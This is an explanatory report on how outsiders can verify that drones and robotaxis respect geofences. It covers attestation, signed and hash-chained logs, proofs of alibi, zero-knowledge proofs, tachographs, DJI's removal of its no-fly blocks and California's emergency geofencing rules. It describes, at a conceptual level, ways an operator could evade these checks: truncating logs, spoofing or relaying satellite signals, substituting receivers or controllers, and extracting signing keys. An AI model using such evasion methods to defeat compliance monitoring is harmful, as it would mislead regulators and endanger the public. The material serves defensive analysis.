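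Two tools from cryptography, hashes and *digital signatures*, make this possible. A hash is the short fingerprint that inspectors use to compare firmware. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs some data, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that it hasn't changed since.

### Checking software as it starts

*Secure boot* is a series of checks that begins when a vehicle's computer starts. The first code to run sits in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. It loads the next program, checks the manufacturer's signature on it, and runs it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the next one in the same way, until the operating system and the autopilot are running. If someone without the manufacturer's private key alters the geofence code, the computer will not run it.

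Old software also has valid signatures, so an owner could reinstall last year's release to exploit a fault that let the vehicle cross its boundary. To prevent this, the hardware has to store the latest version number and reject anything lower.

Secure boot doesn't tell an outsider anything by itself. For that, the vehicle needs remote attestation. As the computer starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and the protected hardware adds the result to a running total:

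new total = hash(old total, new measurement)

Software can add to the total but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program can't erase the evidence that it was loaded. Meyer zum Felde, Reding and Lux (2023), in *D-GATE*, a system for controlling where companies process shared data, describe how an outsider then gets a report:

1. The outsider sends a *nonce*, a random number used only once.
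2. The protected hardware combines the nonce with its measurements and signs the result.
3. The computer's ordinary operating system passes the report back. It can block the report, but any change would invalidate the signature.
4. The outsider checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with those of the approved software.

Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report and send it again after changing the software.

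Meyer zum Felde and colleagues point out that this kind of attestation covers only the state of the software just after it starts. If an intruder takes over a drone in flight through a flaw in approved software, the start-up report will still show nothing wrong. The report may also leave out settings, so a drone running the approved version of PX4 with its fence response set to "do nothing" could produce the same measurements as one that lands at the boundary. An outsider should therefore ask whether the measurements include the boundary file and the fence settings.

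Attestation mainly supports the third claim, that the deployed vehicle still matches the one checked. It is better evidence than the software identification number under UN Regulation 156 because it measures the code itself. It also supports the first claim if someone has established that the approved software contains the limit. It does not support the second claim, because software with a faulty geofence can still pass attestation.

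### Chaining a log

The fourth claim, that the vehicle obeyed the limit on a given journey, needs a record of the journey. In a *hash-chained log*, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a drone records its position at 09:00, 09:01 and 09:02, and the protected hardware signs the last entry. If the operator later alters the 09:00 position, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored at 09:01. The operator can replace the stored hash, but this changes the hash of the 09:01 entry, so the 09:02 entry has to change too. That change invalidates the signature, and the operator doesn't have the key to make a new one.

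Cutting off the end of a log is easier. If the hardware signs the chain every minute and the drone crosses its fence in the twelfth minute, the operator can delete everything after the eleventh and blame a flat battery. The remaining log is genuine and its signature is valid. Requiring a landing entry would expose the gap, but not the reason for it. The drone could also send its latest hash to the regulator every minute, and the operator would later have to produce a log that matches it. A typical hash is only 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal the drone's position.

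The hardware can number the flights so that an auditor can tell when an entire log is missing. If the auditor receives logs 57 and 59, the operator has to explain what happened to 58.

Investigators may find other copies of the evidence from a drone flight in places such as internal memory, a removable card, the pilot's phone and the manufacturer's cloud storage, which Mantas and Patsakis (2021) list in *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* But they may be unable to read even an intact log. DJI, for example, stored flight data in an encrypted, proprietary format, and Mantas and Patsakis knew of only one tool for analysing it, written by researchers. They warn that such tools can stop working when a manufacturer changes its products.

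### Attestation on delivery drones

*Privaros* (Beck, Vijeev and Ganapathy, 2020) describes a system for places that delivery drones visit, such as a university campus. The campus might forbid drones from storing video or require them to fly along set lanes. It can ask a visiting drone for an attestation report to check that the software enforcing these rules is intact.

To check that a drone stays in its lane, Privaros sends every satellite position fix from the drone through a trusted logging program, which stores it in protected hardware or on a trusted server. An auditor can find violations after the flight. The prototype doesn't steer the drone back into its lane, because the test computer wasn't connected to a flight controller.

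In tests, the enforcement increased the delay between programs by 6% to 10% for three larger kinds of message. For two small ones, the delay rose by 25% and 35% but stayed below 2 milliseconds. Power use rose by 12% in one test and by less than 5% in the other four. Passing camera images through an extra program increased the delay from 8.1 to 17.5 milliseconds, even when that program did nothing to the images. A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels about 14 centimetres in the additional time, so these overheads are no obstacle to keeping a log.

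A more serious limitation is that Privaros attests only the drone's companion computer, which runs applications such as image processing. The autopilot runs on a separate flight controller, and Beck and colleagues explain that flight controllers lacked the protected hardware needed for attestation. An autopilot like PX4 also runs its geofence on the flight controller. The campus could therefore confirm that the logging program is genuine but would learn nothing about the geofence. Beck and colleagues suggest that one main board could collect reports from all the others and send the outsider a combined one.

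Researchers at the same institute later built *Privadome* (Pillai, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a system for people who think a drone may have filmed them. The person's phone first queries the regulator's server to find out which drones had that person in view, using a method that hides the person's location from the server. With up to a thousand drones in the city, each query uses up to 6.59 megabytes of mobile data. The person can then ask those drones for a signed audit trail.

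Privadome takes new measurements each time a program starts, so its evidence also covers programs started after the computer was switched on. It also stores the program's manifest, a list of the data it may send and receive. This raised the launch time of a camera program from 4.78 to 10.66 seconds. Such a delay is tolerable before take-off but could be dangerous if a program needed for navigation crashes and has to restart in the air.

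A similar trail could show whether a drone's geofence program started before a flight and had permission to read the drone's position, but not what the program did with that position. Pillai and colleagues also assume that the attested software has no undiscovered flaws and that programs can't communicate outside the permitted channels.

### Using position samples as an alibi

A log records a drone's position only at certain moments, so the drone could enter a forbidden zone between two of them. *AliDrone* (Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a "proof of alibi". A *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of the processor, reads the drone's satellite position, adds the time and signs both. After the flight, the operator sends the signed samples to an auditor, who works out where the drone could have gone between them.

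The drone can have visited a point only if it had time to fly there from the first sample and then on to the second. Suppose the samples are 120 metres and 10 seconds apart, and the drone's top speed is 20 metres per second. It can have flown at most 200 metres. The points it could have reached form an ellipse, with the two samples as its foci. The greatest sideways deviation is at the midpoint, where the drone would be 100 metres from each sample. By Pythagoras' theorem, the deviation is:

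√(100² − 60²) = 80 metres

If two samples are 60 metres and 5 seconds apart, and the longest possible path between them is 100 metres, the drone can stray at most √(50² − 30²) = 40 metres from the straight line between them. The drone has an alibi for a no-fly zone if none of its ellipses touches the zone. For a keep-in fence, every ellipse would have to lie entirely inside the fence.

The result depends heavily on the assumed top speed. Liu and colleagues use the US legal limit of 100 miles per hour, or 44.7 metres per second, which increases the deviation in the first example to about 215 metres. But a dishonest operator may have a drone that can exceed that limit, so an auditor should use the fastest speed the drone model can reach, including any tailwind. The auditor should also allow for position errors. If each sample in the first example could be 5 metres off, the ellipse must allow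 for a 210-metre path, which increases the deviation from 80 to about 86 metres.

Signing each sample takes computing power, so AliDrone samples less often when it is far from a no-fly zone. The team tested this in a car. On a 12-minute drive away from an airport's no-fly zone, one sample per second produced 649 samples, while AliDrone needed only 14. A second drive, of about a mile, passed 94 houses, each treated as a no-fly zone with a radius of 20 feet. Two samples per second left 39 gaps in the alibi, and three per second left 9. AliDrone left one gap, doing about as well as five samples per second.

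That gap occurred when the car was 25 feet (7.6 metres) from a zone and the receiver missed an update, leaving 0.4 seconds between samples. At the assumed top speed, a drone can fly 17.9 metres in that time, enough to reach the zone and return. Under AliDrone's rules, the operator has to prove that the drone could not have entered, so the auditor would record a violation. This rule removes the incentive to lose a log, but an honest operator could be punished for a receiver fault. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring drones to stay a few metres farther from zones.

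AliDrone used an average of 1.5% of the processor on the team's small computer during the residential drive. That test used 1,024-bit keys, which have been too short under US government guidance for more than a decade. With 2,048-bit keys, the computer couldn't sign five samples per second. Newer processors and faster signature methods would probably solve this.

### A valid signature on a false position

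The signature shows what the receiver reported, which may differ from where the drone was. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could connect a fake receiver and have the protected hardware sign invented positions. Their own tests show how this could happen, because they recorded the car's positions and later replayed them to the signing software as if they were current. They suggest that manufacturers build the receiver into the drone's electronics to make it harder to replace.

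An operator can also deceive a genuine receiver by spoofing its signals. AliDrone doesn't protect against spoofing, which is especially hard to prevent when the operator owns the drone and can work on it undisturbed. A simpler method is to remove the receiver and signing computer and leave them in a car inside the fence while the drone flies without them.

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) makes it harder to spoof a receiver with forged navigation messages, which contain a satellite's orbit and clock data. OSNMA adds a short authentication tag, and the satellite releases the key for checking that tag about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the message until the key arrives. A forger would need the key before its release to make a valid tag for a false message. The keys form a hash chain, so a receiver can check that each new one comes from Galileo. The receiver's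 clock must be roughly right, or a forger could use keys that Galileo has already released.

The EU began public testing of OSNMA in 2021 and declared it operational in July 2025. The service is free, but only receivers that support it can check the tags.

OSNMA authenticates the content of the message, but a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times. An attacker can therefore shift the calculated position by rebroadcasting genuine signals with small delays. A dishonest operator could put an antenna at a permitted location and relay its signals to the vehicle. The receiver would then report the antenna's location, and every authentication tag would be valid. OSNMA also can't help if the operator has replaced the receiver.

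Another approach is to measure the vehicle's position with outside equipment. *Is Alice Really in Wonderland?* (2024) notes that current systems for identifying drones in flight check a drone's identity but trust the position it reports, and proposes checking that position with short-range radio. Someone would have to install and maintain the radio equipment wherever the check is needed. Meyer zum Felde and colleagues estimate a computer's location from network delays to many reference computers. They cite earlier work with a median error of about 4 kilometres. That might be accurate enough to tell which region a vehicle is in, but not which side of a street it is on.

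### Proving compliance without revealing the route

Detailed logs reveal the addresses of a delivery drone's customers and where a robotaxi's passengers went. Operators therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold logs, but an operator with something to hide can give the same reason.

Liu and colleagues suggest a simple compromise in which the operator encrypts every sample with a different key before sending it to the auditor. If a landowner complains about a drone at 14:05, the operator releases only the keys for the samples just before and after that time, so the auditor sees only a few seconds of the flight. But this method depends on someone seeing the drone and complaining.

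A *zero-knowledge proof* can go further, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a geofence, it could show that a hidden position lies inside a public polygon. According to TUM (2025), a team at the Technical University of Munich has developed efficient proofs of this kind that use floating-point numbers, the format that caused the rounding errors in point-in-polygon software.

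*Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to reduce the computation in a zone check. The method lays a grid over the map and stores the distance from each grid point to the zone's boundary, so the proof needs only the four stored distances around the hidden position. In a 2-kilometre square of Beijing with 1,052 zones, a 16 × 16 grid gave the right answer for about 61% of test positions, compared with about 1% for a method that marked each grid square as inside or outside, but its proofs took about 1.4 times as long to check.

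The accuracy for a single geofence is higher than these figures, because an answer counted as correct only if it was correct for every zone. But the errors come from approximating the boundary, so a vehicle slightly over the boundary might pass the check. An auditor could compensate by checking against a smaller polygon than the permit allows. Lee and colleagues tested only single positions and left whole journeys for future work. A private version of AliDrone would have to prove that every ellipse stays clear of the forbidden zones, which is considerably more complicated.

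*ZAPS* (Naziri, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a delivery drone to prove it followed flight rules while keeping its path secret. The method requires a one-time setup using secret random numbers, which somebody must then destroy because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. As with signed logs, the proof doesn't establish that its input is true, so an operator could supply an invented path and still produce a mathematically valid proof.

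*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in theory. In a *position verification* protocol, several stations send signals to a device and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a device that is too far away will reply too late. This works against one dishonest device, but several cooperating devices can defeat any such protocol that uses only ordinary signals, because each can sit near a different station and reply on time. Quantum signals can prevent this attack if the attackers share only limited quantum entanglement.

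Girish and colleagues add privacy by having the device encrypt its replies and commit to the key in advance. The device can later prove a statement about the past, for example that it wasn't near a certain place at noon yesterday, or that a weapon stayed within a country's borders. Their model assumes that everyone knows the time and their own position exactly, so it is far from a working product. The proof also shows only where the replying device was, so an inspector would still have to check that the device was attached to the vehicle.

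### India's signed permissions

India put signed permissions and flight logs for drones into law in December 2018 under the name "No Permission, No Take-off". As Beck and colleagues describe the procedure, the operator marked the intended flight area on a government website called Digital Sky. If the area was acceptable, the aviation authority's server returned a digitally signed permission, and the drone had to check the signature before it could take off. Operators also had to submit signed logs after their flights.

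Under India's drone certification, a level 0 drone could keep its private key in ordinary software, while a level 1 drone had to keep it in protected hardware. An operator who copied the key from a level 0 drone could write a false log on a laptop and sign it.

The government replaced this regime with the much lighter Drone Rules in August 2021. Drones no longer needed permission to fly in "green" zones, which cover most of the country and generally extend up to 400 feet. "No Permission, No Take-off" became one of several safety features, along with geofencing and real-time tracking, that the government could require later with at least six months' notice. The rules set no date, and by late 2025 the government had not announced one.

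The original requirement therefore lasted less than three years, which is too short to show how well signed logs withstand persistent cheating. The change was part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork for the drone industry.

### Tachographs in European trucks

The EU has used digital tachographs since 2006 to record how long truck and coach drivers work. Drivers and their employers can both gain from hiding excess hours, so the designers had to assume that the people who had the device might want to falsify its records.

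The EU protects tachograph records with cryptography and physical checks. A motion sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted data to the recording unit, and seals show whether anyone has disturbed either device. Approved workshops install and calibrate the equipment, then inspect it at least every two years. Officers can download the records and examine the seals at the roadside. With newer "smart" tachographs, they can also read some data by radio from passing trucks to decide which to stop, but they can't issue a fine based on a radio reading alone.

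Smart tachographs have been compulsory in new trucks since 2019, and a second version has been compulsory since August 2023. They record the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. The second version also records border crossings and can use OSNMA. These positions are too far apart to check a city boundary. At 90 kilometres per hour, a truck can cover 270 kilometres in three hours. If two recorded positions are 200 kilometres apart, then by AliDrone's formula the truck could have strayed about 91 kilometres from the straight line between them.

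Drivers have still cheated tachographs by using other people's driver cards, holding magnets against older motion sensors and installing devices that alter the sensor's signal. Smart tachographs counter some of this by comparing the sensor's data with satellite positioning and recording any conflict, so a cheat has to falsify both sources consistently. Autonomous vehicles could use the same check with wheel sensors and cameras.

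The rate of tachograph fraud is hard to estimate from roadside checks. Suppose 200 of 10,000 trucks have altered tachographs, a rate of 2%, and officers recognise one alteration in four. If they stop all 10,000 trucks, they will find 50 cases and report a rate of 0.5%. If they stop only the 1,000 most suspicious trucks, and these include 100 of the altered ones, they will find 25 cases and report 2.5%. Anyone using such statistics needs to know how the officers chose the trucks and how thoroughly they searched them.

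### Who holds the signing keys

The European Commission's research centre holds the root key for tachographs and certifies the keys of national authorities, which certify the keys used in cards and recording units. An officer can therefore check a record without relying on the truck's owner.

A drone regulator needs a similar arrangement. In AliDrone, the manufacturer creates the signing key inside the protected hardware, and the auditor receives the matching public key when the drone is registered. The manufacturer has to vouch for that public key, because otherwise an operator could create a key pair on a laptop, register the public key and sign anything with the private one.

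Attackers can also extract keys from protected hardware. In 2018, researchers used a processor flaw called Foreshadow to extract the key that Intel's SGX hardware uses to sign attestation reports. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract such keys from newer server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Both attacks targeted computers rather than drones or cars, but a vehicle's owner has years of physical access in which to try something similar. If every vehicle has its own key, the regulator can revoke a stolen one without rejecting the whole fleet's logs.

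An attestation key identifies only the chip that holds it, even if nobody has stolen the key. An operator could therefore install a different controller in the car and keep the genuine one running on a shelf to answer every attestation request. To prevent this, the manufacturer can pair the genuine controller with the brakes and steering so that they accept commands only from it. Inspectors can then check the pairing and the seals when they visit.

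These measures are of little use if the company under suspicion holds the keys. A robotaxi company that builds its own cars could sign a false log. A regulator can at least require the company to send a hash of each day's log by midnight, so that it can't rewrite the log after learning of a complaint. The regulator can then ask for the positions of a few cars at times when roadside cameras recorded them. When it sent the hash, the company wouldn't have known which sightings the regulator would choose.

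## Drones observed in use

An outsider who doesn't trust a vehicle's own records can watch where it goes. Drones suit this method because many broadcast their position by radio. Most of the drones in these studies have a human pilot, but their geofences work like those on autonomous ones. Much of the evidence concerns DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the American drone market. DJI blocked its drones from entering certain areas for more than a decade, then replaced the blocks with warnings.

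### From no-fly zones to warnings

DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013 around sensitive sites such as airports and prisons. *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) describes a new version that the company announced in November 2015. This version added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires, and let users with a verified account lift some blocks themselves.

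*Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions* (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023) lists five kinds of zone in a later version of DJI's geofencing. To fly in the strictest kind, a pilot had to send DJI proof of permission from the authority in charge of the area. In the mildest, the app displayed a warning but did not stop the drone.

DJI (2025) reports that it removed the blocks in stages, starting in January 2024 with the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. The United States followed on 13 January 2025, and the remaining EU countries were due to change that month. On 17 November 2025, DJI began extending the change to all its other markets and said it would close its unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

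DJI mainly argues that the pilot is responsible for a flight. It points out that regulators had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and chose other measures, such as Remote ID and automated flight approvals. The EU's geo-awareness rules, for instance, require only warnings. DJI also had practical reasons. A pilot with instant FAA approval still had to wait for DJI to review a separate request, which could take hours or days, according to DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025). DJI's airport zones also followed an international template that didn't always match the FAA's map, so they could block legal flights.

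Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes his posts, which don't include the evidence. DJI doesn't provide support for its own claim that the European change produced "no evidence of increased risk" either.

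DJI also says that its system was always for education and never for enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that drones would by default "not fly into or take off in" sensitive places. The company is more convincing when it argues that geofencing was never foolproof, as its policy chief Adam Welsh does in TechSpot's *DJI takes risky bet, removes no-fly zones*.

### How an update withdrew the limit

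If an airport had tested a DJI drone inside a no-fly zone in December 2024, the drone would have refused to take off, and the airport could have truthfully reported that the geofence worked. If the drone's owner had connected the flight app to the internet a few weeks later and tapped "Update", the same drone would have displayed a warning and taken off in a repeat test, even though nobody had tampered with it and nothing was broken.

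Remote attestation might not have revealed the change, because DJI said the update replaced its zone data, and an attestation report may cover only programs.

DJI didn't need a regulator's permission to remove its geofence blocks because they were voluntary. An authority that relies on a voluntary limit can at least keep a few ordinary drones, update them as any owner would, and repeat its tests after each update. It would then notice if the manufacturer removed the limit without announcing it. To prevent the removal, it would need a legal requirement or a contract with the manufacturer.

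### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, a DJI Mini struck the wing of a Canadian "Super Scooper" aircraft that was fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that a temporary FAA restriction covered the area. DJI removed its flight blocks in the United States four days later, so the removal can't have caused the collision.

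It is less clear why the existing geofence didn't prevent the flight. Hunterbrook quotes the trade site DroneXL, which says a drone needed an internet connection during pre-flight to receive a new restriction. A pilot who stayed offline could have flown with an old map, as the pilot in the Staten Island collision did. The pilot might instead have unlocked the zone, or the geofence might have malfunctioned. To determine which happened, an investigator would need the zone data on the drone, the app's record of warnings and unlocks, and the flight log.

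If the drone had had a current, locked zone for the fire loaded, it would probably have stopped at the edge. After the January update, it would only have warned the pilot. The collision illustrates what a working block could prevent, but one case can't establish how often the blocks worked, and flights that a geofence prevented don't appear in collision counts.

Remote ID may not have helped either, because the drone weighed less than 250 grams, and Engadget notes that pilots can switch off the broadcast on such light models. DJI gave the FBI the owner's email address and shipping details, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025). DroneDJ reports that the pilot was later sentenced to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and fined $156,000.

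### Sightings and near misses

A rise in pilots' drone reports after DJI removed its geofences would not by itself show that the removal increased incursions. The FAA has collected these reports since late 2014. *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Wallace, Robbins and colleagues, 2020) gives 1,210 reports for 2015 and 2,308 for 2018, so the count nearly doubled while DJI's geofences were still in force. More drones, or more pilots who know how to report them, could produce such an increase.

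Many reports are also unreliable. In August 2021, news agencies reported that a drone had hit an airliner near Chicago, but the FAA later said the object was probably a balloon. Analysts also disagree on how to classify the reports. The 2023 paper by Wallace and colleagues compares two studies of overlapping periods that ended in 2015. The share of cases classified as near misses was 35.5% in one study and 3.5% in the other, partly because they used different definitions.

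Pilots miss many drones too. General Aviation News (2020) cites research at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in which skilled pilots approaching a runway usually couldn't see nearby drones, especially hovering ones. The FAA received 21 reports of drone sightings around Daytona Beach airport in Florida in about ten years. Radio sensors there recorded 161 drone flights above the mapped height limits in roughly seven months of 2024.

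Sensors can measure near misses more objectively, but near misses are so rare that one drone pilot can account for much of a year's count. Wallace and colleagues analysed data from Dallas-Fort Worth airport from August 2018 to July 2021. They compared 459,549 DJI drone flights with the tracks of crewed aircraft and found 24 cases in which the two came within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other. One was in 2019 and 14 were in 2020. A single drone accounted for eight of those 14 by flying along a runway's approach path for 84 minutes while airliners were landing.

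### Matching flights to the map

*Remote ID* is a broadcast of a drone's identity and position during flight. The FAA has required it for most registered drones since 2023, and anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can record it. Earlier studies used AeroScope, a DJI device that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller.

Researchers can compare these recordings with the FAA's maps, which divide the airspace around many airports into small rectangles. Each rectangle has a maximum height for drones, from 0 to 400 feet (122 metres). The researchers compare the drone's height at each recorded position with the limit for the rectangle below it. They then check whether LAANC, the FAA's automated approval system, had approved a flight for that place and time.

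In 2019, Wallace, Robbins and colleagues did this for 30 days at Daytona Beach with an AeroScope. A larger study for the FAA used Remote ID between November 2023 and November 2024. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), from a group of universities that does research for the agency, gives results for three airports:

| Airport and period | Flights in mapped area | Above the height limit | Matched to an approval |
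|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona Beach, August–September 2019 | 271 | 34.3% | 7.0% |
| Daytona Beach, 2024 | 335 | 48.1% | 53% |
| Columbus, Indiana, 2023–24 | 409 | 53.3% | 19% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana, 2023–24 | 376 | 26.3% | 32% |

These percentages are not violation rates, because a pilot may have had a waiver or other permission that the researchers couldn't see. The matching can also miss violations, because an approval doesn't identify a particular drone. If one pilot has permission and another flies without it in the same rectangle at the same time, both flights count as matched.

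The height limits also differ from the boundaries of DJI's geofences, so a drone could break a 200-foot limit in a place where DJI had never blocked flights. The Dallas study came closer to testing the geofences because DJI gave the researchers its zone files. Ten of the near misses involved airliners in the airport's approach and departure corridors, and all ten were inside areas where DJI restricted flight. Wallace and colleagues infer that the pilots had either obtained an unlock or bypassed the geofence. One drone caused eight of the ten cases, so at most three drones were involved. These cases show that DJI's geofences didn't keep every drone out, but they don't show what share of attempted flights the geofences stopped.

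### Did incursions rise after the removal?

A follow-up ASSURE project provides data from after the American change. Its first report covers November 2024 to December 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that 58.0% of operations were above the mapped height limit.

The new figure of 58.0% is an increase if the researchers counted flights, but a decrease if they counted Remote ID messages. In the earlier study, 478 of the 1,120 flights at the three airports (42.7%) went above the limit at some point, and 203,131 of 329,399 messages (61.7%) came from above it. Counting messages gives long flights more weight. The article refers to both "telemetry" and "operations", so the researchers could have counted either.

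Even a like-for-like increase in the percentage wouldn't prove that the removal caused it. The two projects cover different places, and ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* calls the new findings preliminary and mentions data quality problems. At Daytona Beach, the share of flights above the limit was already higher in 2024, before DJI removed anything, than in 2019, although the change of sensor may explain part of that.

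Another recent project recorded 335 flights by 150 drones in 92 days near Fort Lauderdale's airport. Johnson reports in *SMALL UAS DETECTION* that many exceeded the mapped heights, but the summary gives no percentage and no earlier period for comparison.

These figures therefore don't establish whether incursions rose. A better test would use the same sensors before and after the change to measure the share of detected flights that were inside DJI's former no-fly zones. DJI removed the blocks in Europe in stages, so researchers could compare countries. If incursions rose in early 2024 in the countries that had lost their blocks, but not in those that still had them, the removal would be a likely cause. Researchers would need sensors that were already running in both groups of countries and would have to allow for pilots who updated late.

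### What the sensors miss

Remote ID has a short range. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that Remote ID sensors were reliable within a mile and almost never detected a drone beyond ten miles. A sensor at an airport terminal may therefore miss a drone near the far end of an approach path.

Many drones may not broadcast Remote ID. In April 2025, about 50% of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones in the United States listed Remote ID equipment, according to ASSURE. These figures exclude unregistered drones and don't show how many pilots had the equipment switched on. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* disputes DJI's claim that Remote ID makes enforcement much easier, citing technical limits and probably low compliance among older drones.

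Undetected drones distort the results most when people who break the rules are less likely to broadcast. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flights enter a restricted zone. If sensors detect 80% of the lawful flights but only 30% of the unlawful ones, they will record 720 lawful and 30 unlawful flights. The apparent violation rate will be 4%, while the true rate is 10%.

Someone who builds a drone from parts can run PX4 or ArduPilot, set no geofence and leave out the broadcast equipment. Neither Remote ID nor AeroScope would detect such a drone, which may be one reason DJI's share of detected drones is as high as 96%. Radar or cameras can detect a drone that doesn't broadcast, but they don't usually identify its owner.

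Remote ID broadcasts can also be false. Spoofing can corrupt the position in a message, as it can in a flight log, and a person with a transmitter could broadcast messages for a drone that doesn't exist. Several receivers can check a suspicious message by comparing when the signal reached each one.

Even an accurate position doesn't show why a drone was there. On 24 July 2024, the FAA restricted flights over part of Indianapolis for a VIP visit. ASSURE's sensors recorded two DJI drones in the area while the restriction was in force. The researchers suspected that at least one belonged to the police, who were exempt, but couldn't confirm it. A home-built drone might have had no geofence, but DJI was still blocking flights in its American no-fly zones at the time. The pilots may have unlocked the area, the drones may not have received the restriction, or their geofences may have failed.

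The serial number in a drone's broadcast identifies the manufacturer, which can say whether that model had a geofence. If the drone is a DJI model, the company's unlocking records could then show whether the pilot had asked to enter the geofenced area. Once the unlocking service closes, investigators will have no such requests to check for new flights.

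## Robotaxis ordered to stay out of an area

A robotaxi may already be driving down a street when a fire breaks out there and firefighters need the street clear, whereas a drone's no-fly zone is usually on the map before the drone takes off. Since 1 July 2026, California officials have been able to send robotaxi companies emergency geofencing messages for such cases. In the same year, San Francisco restricted robotaxis around its waterfront during big events, and the California DMV barred one company, Waymo, from the state's freeways. Outsiders can check some of these limits much more easily than others.

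### The two-minute message

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, sets the rules for emergency geofencing messages. A police officer, firefighter or dispatcher can identify the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method. The official must state how long the restriction will last and can extend it later. The company then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified".

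To stay out of an area, a robotaxi needs a boundary, but an address gives it only a point. If a dispatcher sends "500 Main Street", one company might draw a circle with a 50-metre radius while another closes the whole block, and both could truthfully say that their cars avoided the area. To check compliance, an outsider therefore needs both the message and the shape the company drew. Coordinates for each corner would remove the ambiguity, but a firefighter outside a burning building may not have time to work them out.

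Two minutes is also long enough for a car to arrive. At 10 metres per second, a robotaxi covers 1.2 kilometres in that time, so a car that was a kilometre away when the message came in could enter the area before the company had to act.

Officials may have to wait before they can send messages, because the company has 30 business days after an official gives notice to explain how to send them. A fire department that gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August for the details.

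The statute applies the two-minute duty to driverless heavy trucks as well as cars. But the California DMV requires manufacturers to certify compliance only for vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so a truck company may not mention the duty in its permit application.

Neither the statute nor the DMV's testing rules require anyone to publish the messages or report how the cars responded. An outsider who wants to know how well the system works has to ask the agencies that send the messages. These agencies should have their own dispatch records.

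### Three versions of the duty

In April 2025, the California DMV published draft rules that defined the area in a message as one where the operation of autonomous vehicles "is prohibited". The DMV dropped that phrase from the rules it adopted a year later, which follow the statute instead. Its press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), issued the day the rules were approved, described the duty in terms closer to the draft.

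| Text | What should happen | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Draft definition, April 2025 | No autonomous vehicle operates in the area | When the agency that sent the message allows travel again |
| Statute and adopted rules | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | After the period the official set or extended |
| Press release, April 2026 | Cars in the area leave and no others enter | When the incident is over |

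Suppose a gas leak closes a street at 14:00 and the official's message sets a one-hour restriction. The repair takes longer, and nobody remembers to extend the restriction. If a robotaxi enters the street at 15:30, it breaks the limit as the draft and the press release describe it, but its company has complied with the adopted rules.

The main text of the press release is inconsistent with its list of highlights, which says that companies must "direct their fleets to leave", close to the adopted wording. A city official who read only the main text would expect the street to be clear of robotaxis, while a company's lawyer who read the rules would expect the company to send an instruction.

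### What a message log can prove

Suppose that police send a message at 20:00:00, the company receives it immediately, and its server sends an instruction to every car at 20:01:30. A log of these times proves that the company did its duty under the adopted rules, but the log would be the same whether or not the cars then left the area. Three cars could still be there at 20:30 because one is stuck behind a fire engine, another lost its radio link and never received the instruction, and the third received it but can't find a way out.

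The log is therefore good evidence of the company's actions, but it provides almost no evidence of what the cars did, so the company would need to produce the cars' positions to show that the area was clear. The official can at least check the log's starting point against the time the message went out.

The adopted wording is defensible because a company controls when it sends an instruction but can't guarantee that a car has room to leave. Under a flat prohibition, a company could be in breach because a police officer had told its car to stay where it was. The prohibition might also encourage companies to program cars to make hurried U-turns among people fighting a fire.

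A regulator could get better evidence without changing this wording by asking for a second record. For example, the company could list every car still in the area ten minutes after each message, with its position and the reason it is still there. Companies should be able to produce this list easily, because the statute already requires them to monitor the status of each driverless car continuously.

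The press release warns that a company whose cars violate a restriction may lose its permit or face new limits on it. If the company sent its instruction on time, the two-minute duty alone would give the DMV little basis for either penalty. But the DMV can also restrict or suspend a testing permit when a company's cars pose an unreasonable risk, and a car that keeps blocking firefighters might well pose such a risk.

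### Which records the DMV can demand

The DMV's testing rules require several kinds of records that could show where a car went. These rules cover companies with testing permits, so an outsider would need to check which of them also apply to a company that carries paying passengers under a deployment permit. Most of the records are required only when specific events occur, and driving into a closed area is not one of them.

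A collision is one such event. The car must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before the impact, and the company must keep the data for three years. A car that drives through a construction zone without a collision doesn't have to store this data.

The company also reports hard braking, meaning any braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A car may brake hard enough to be reported if it detects a row of cones late, but not if it never detects them.

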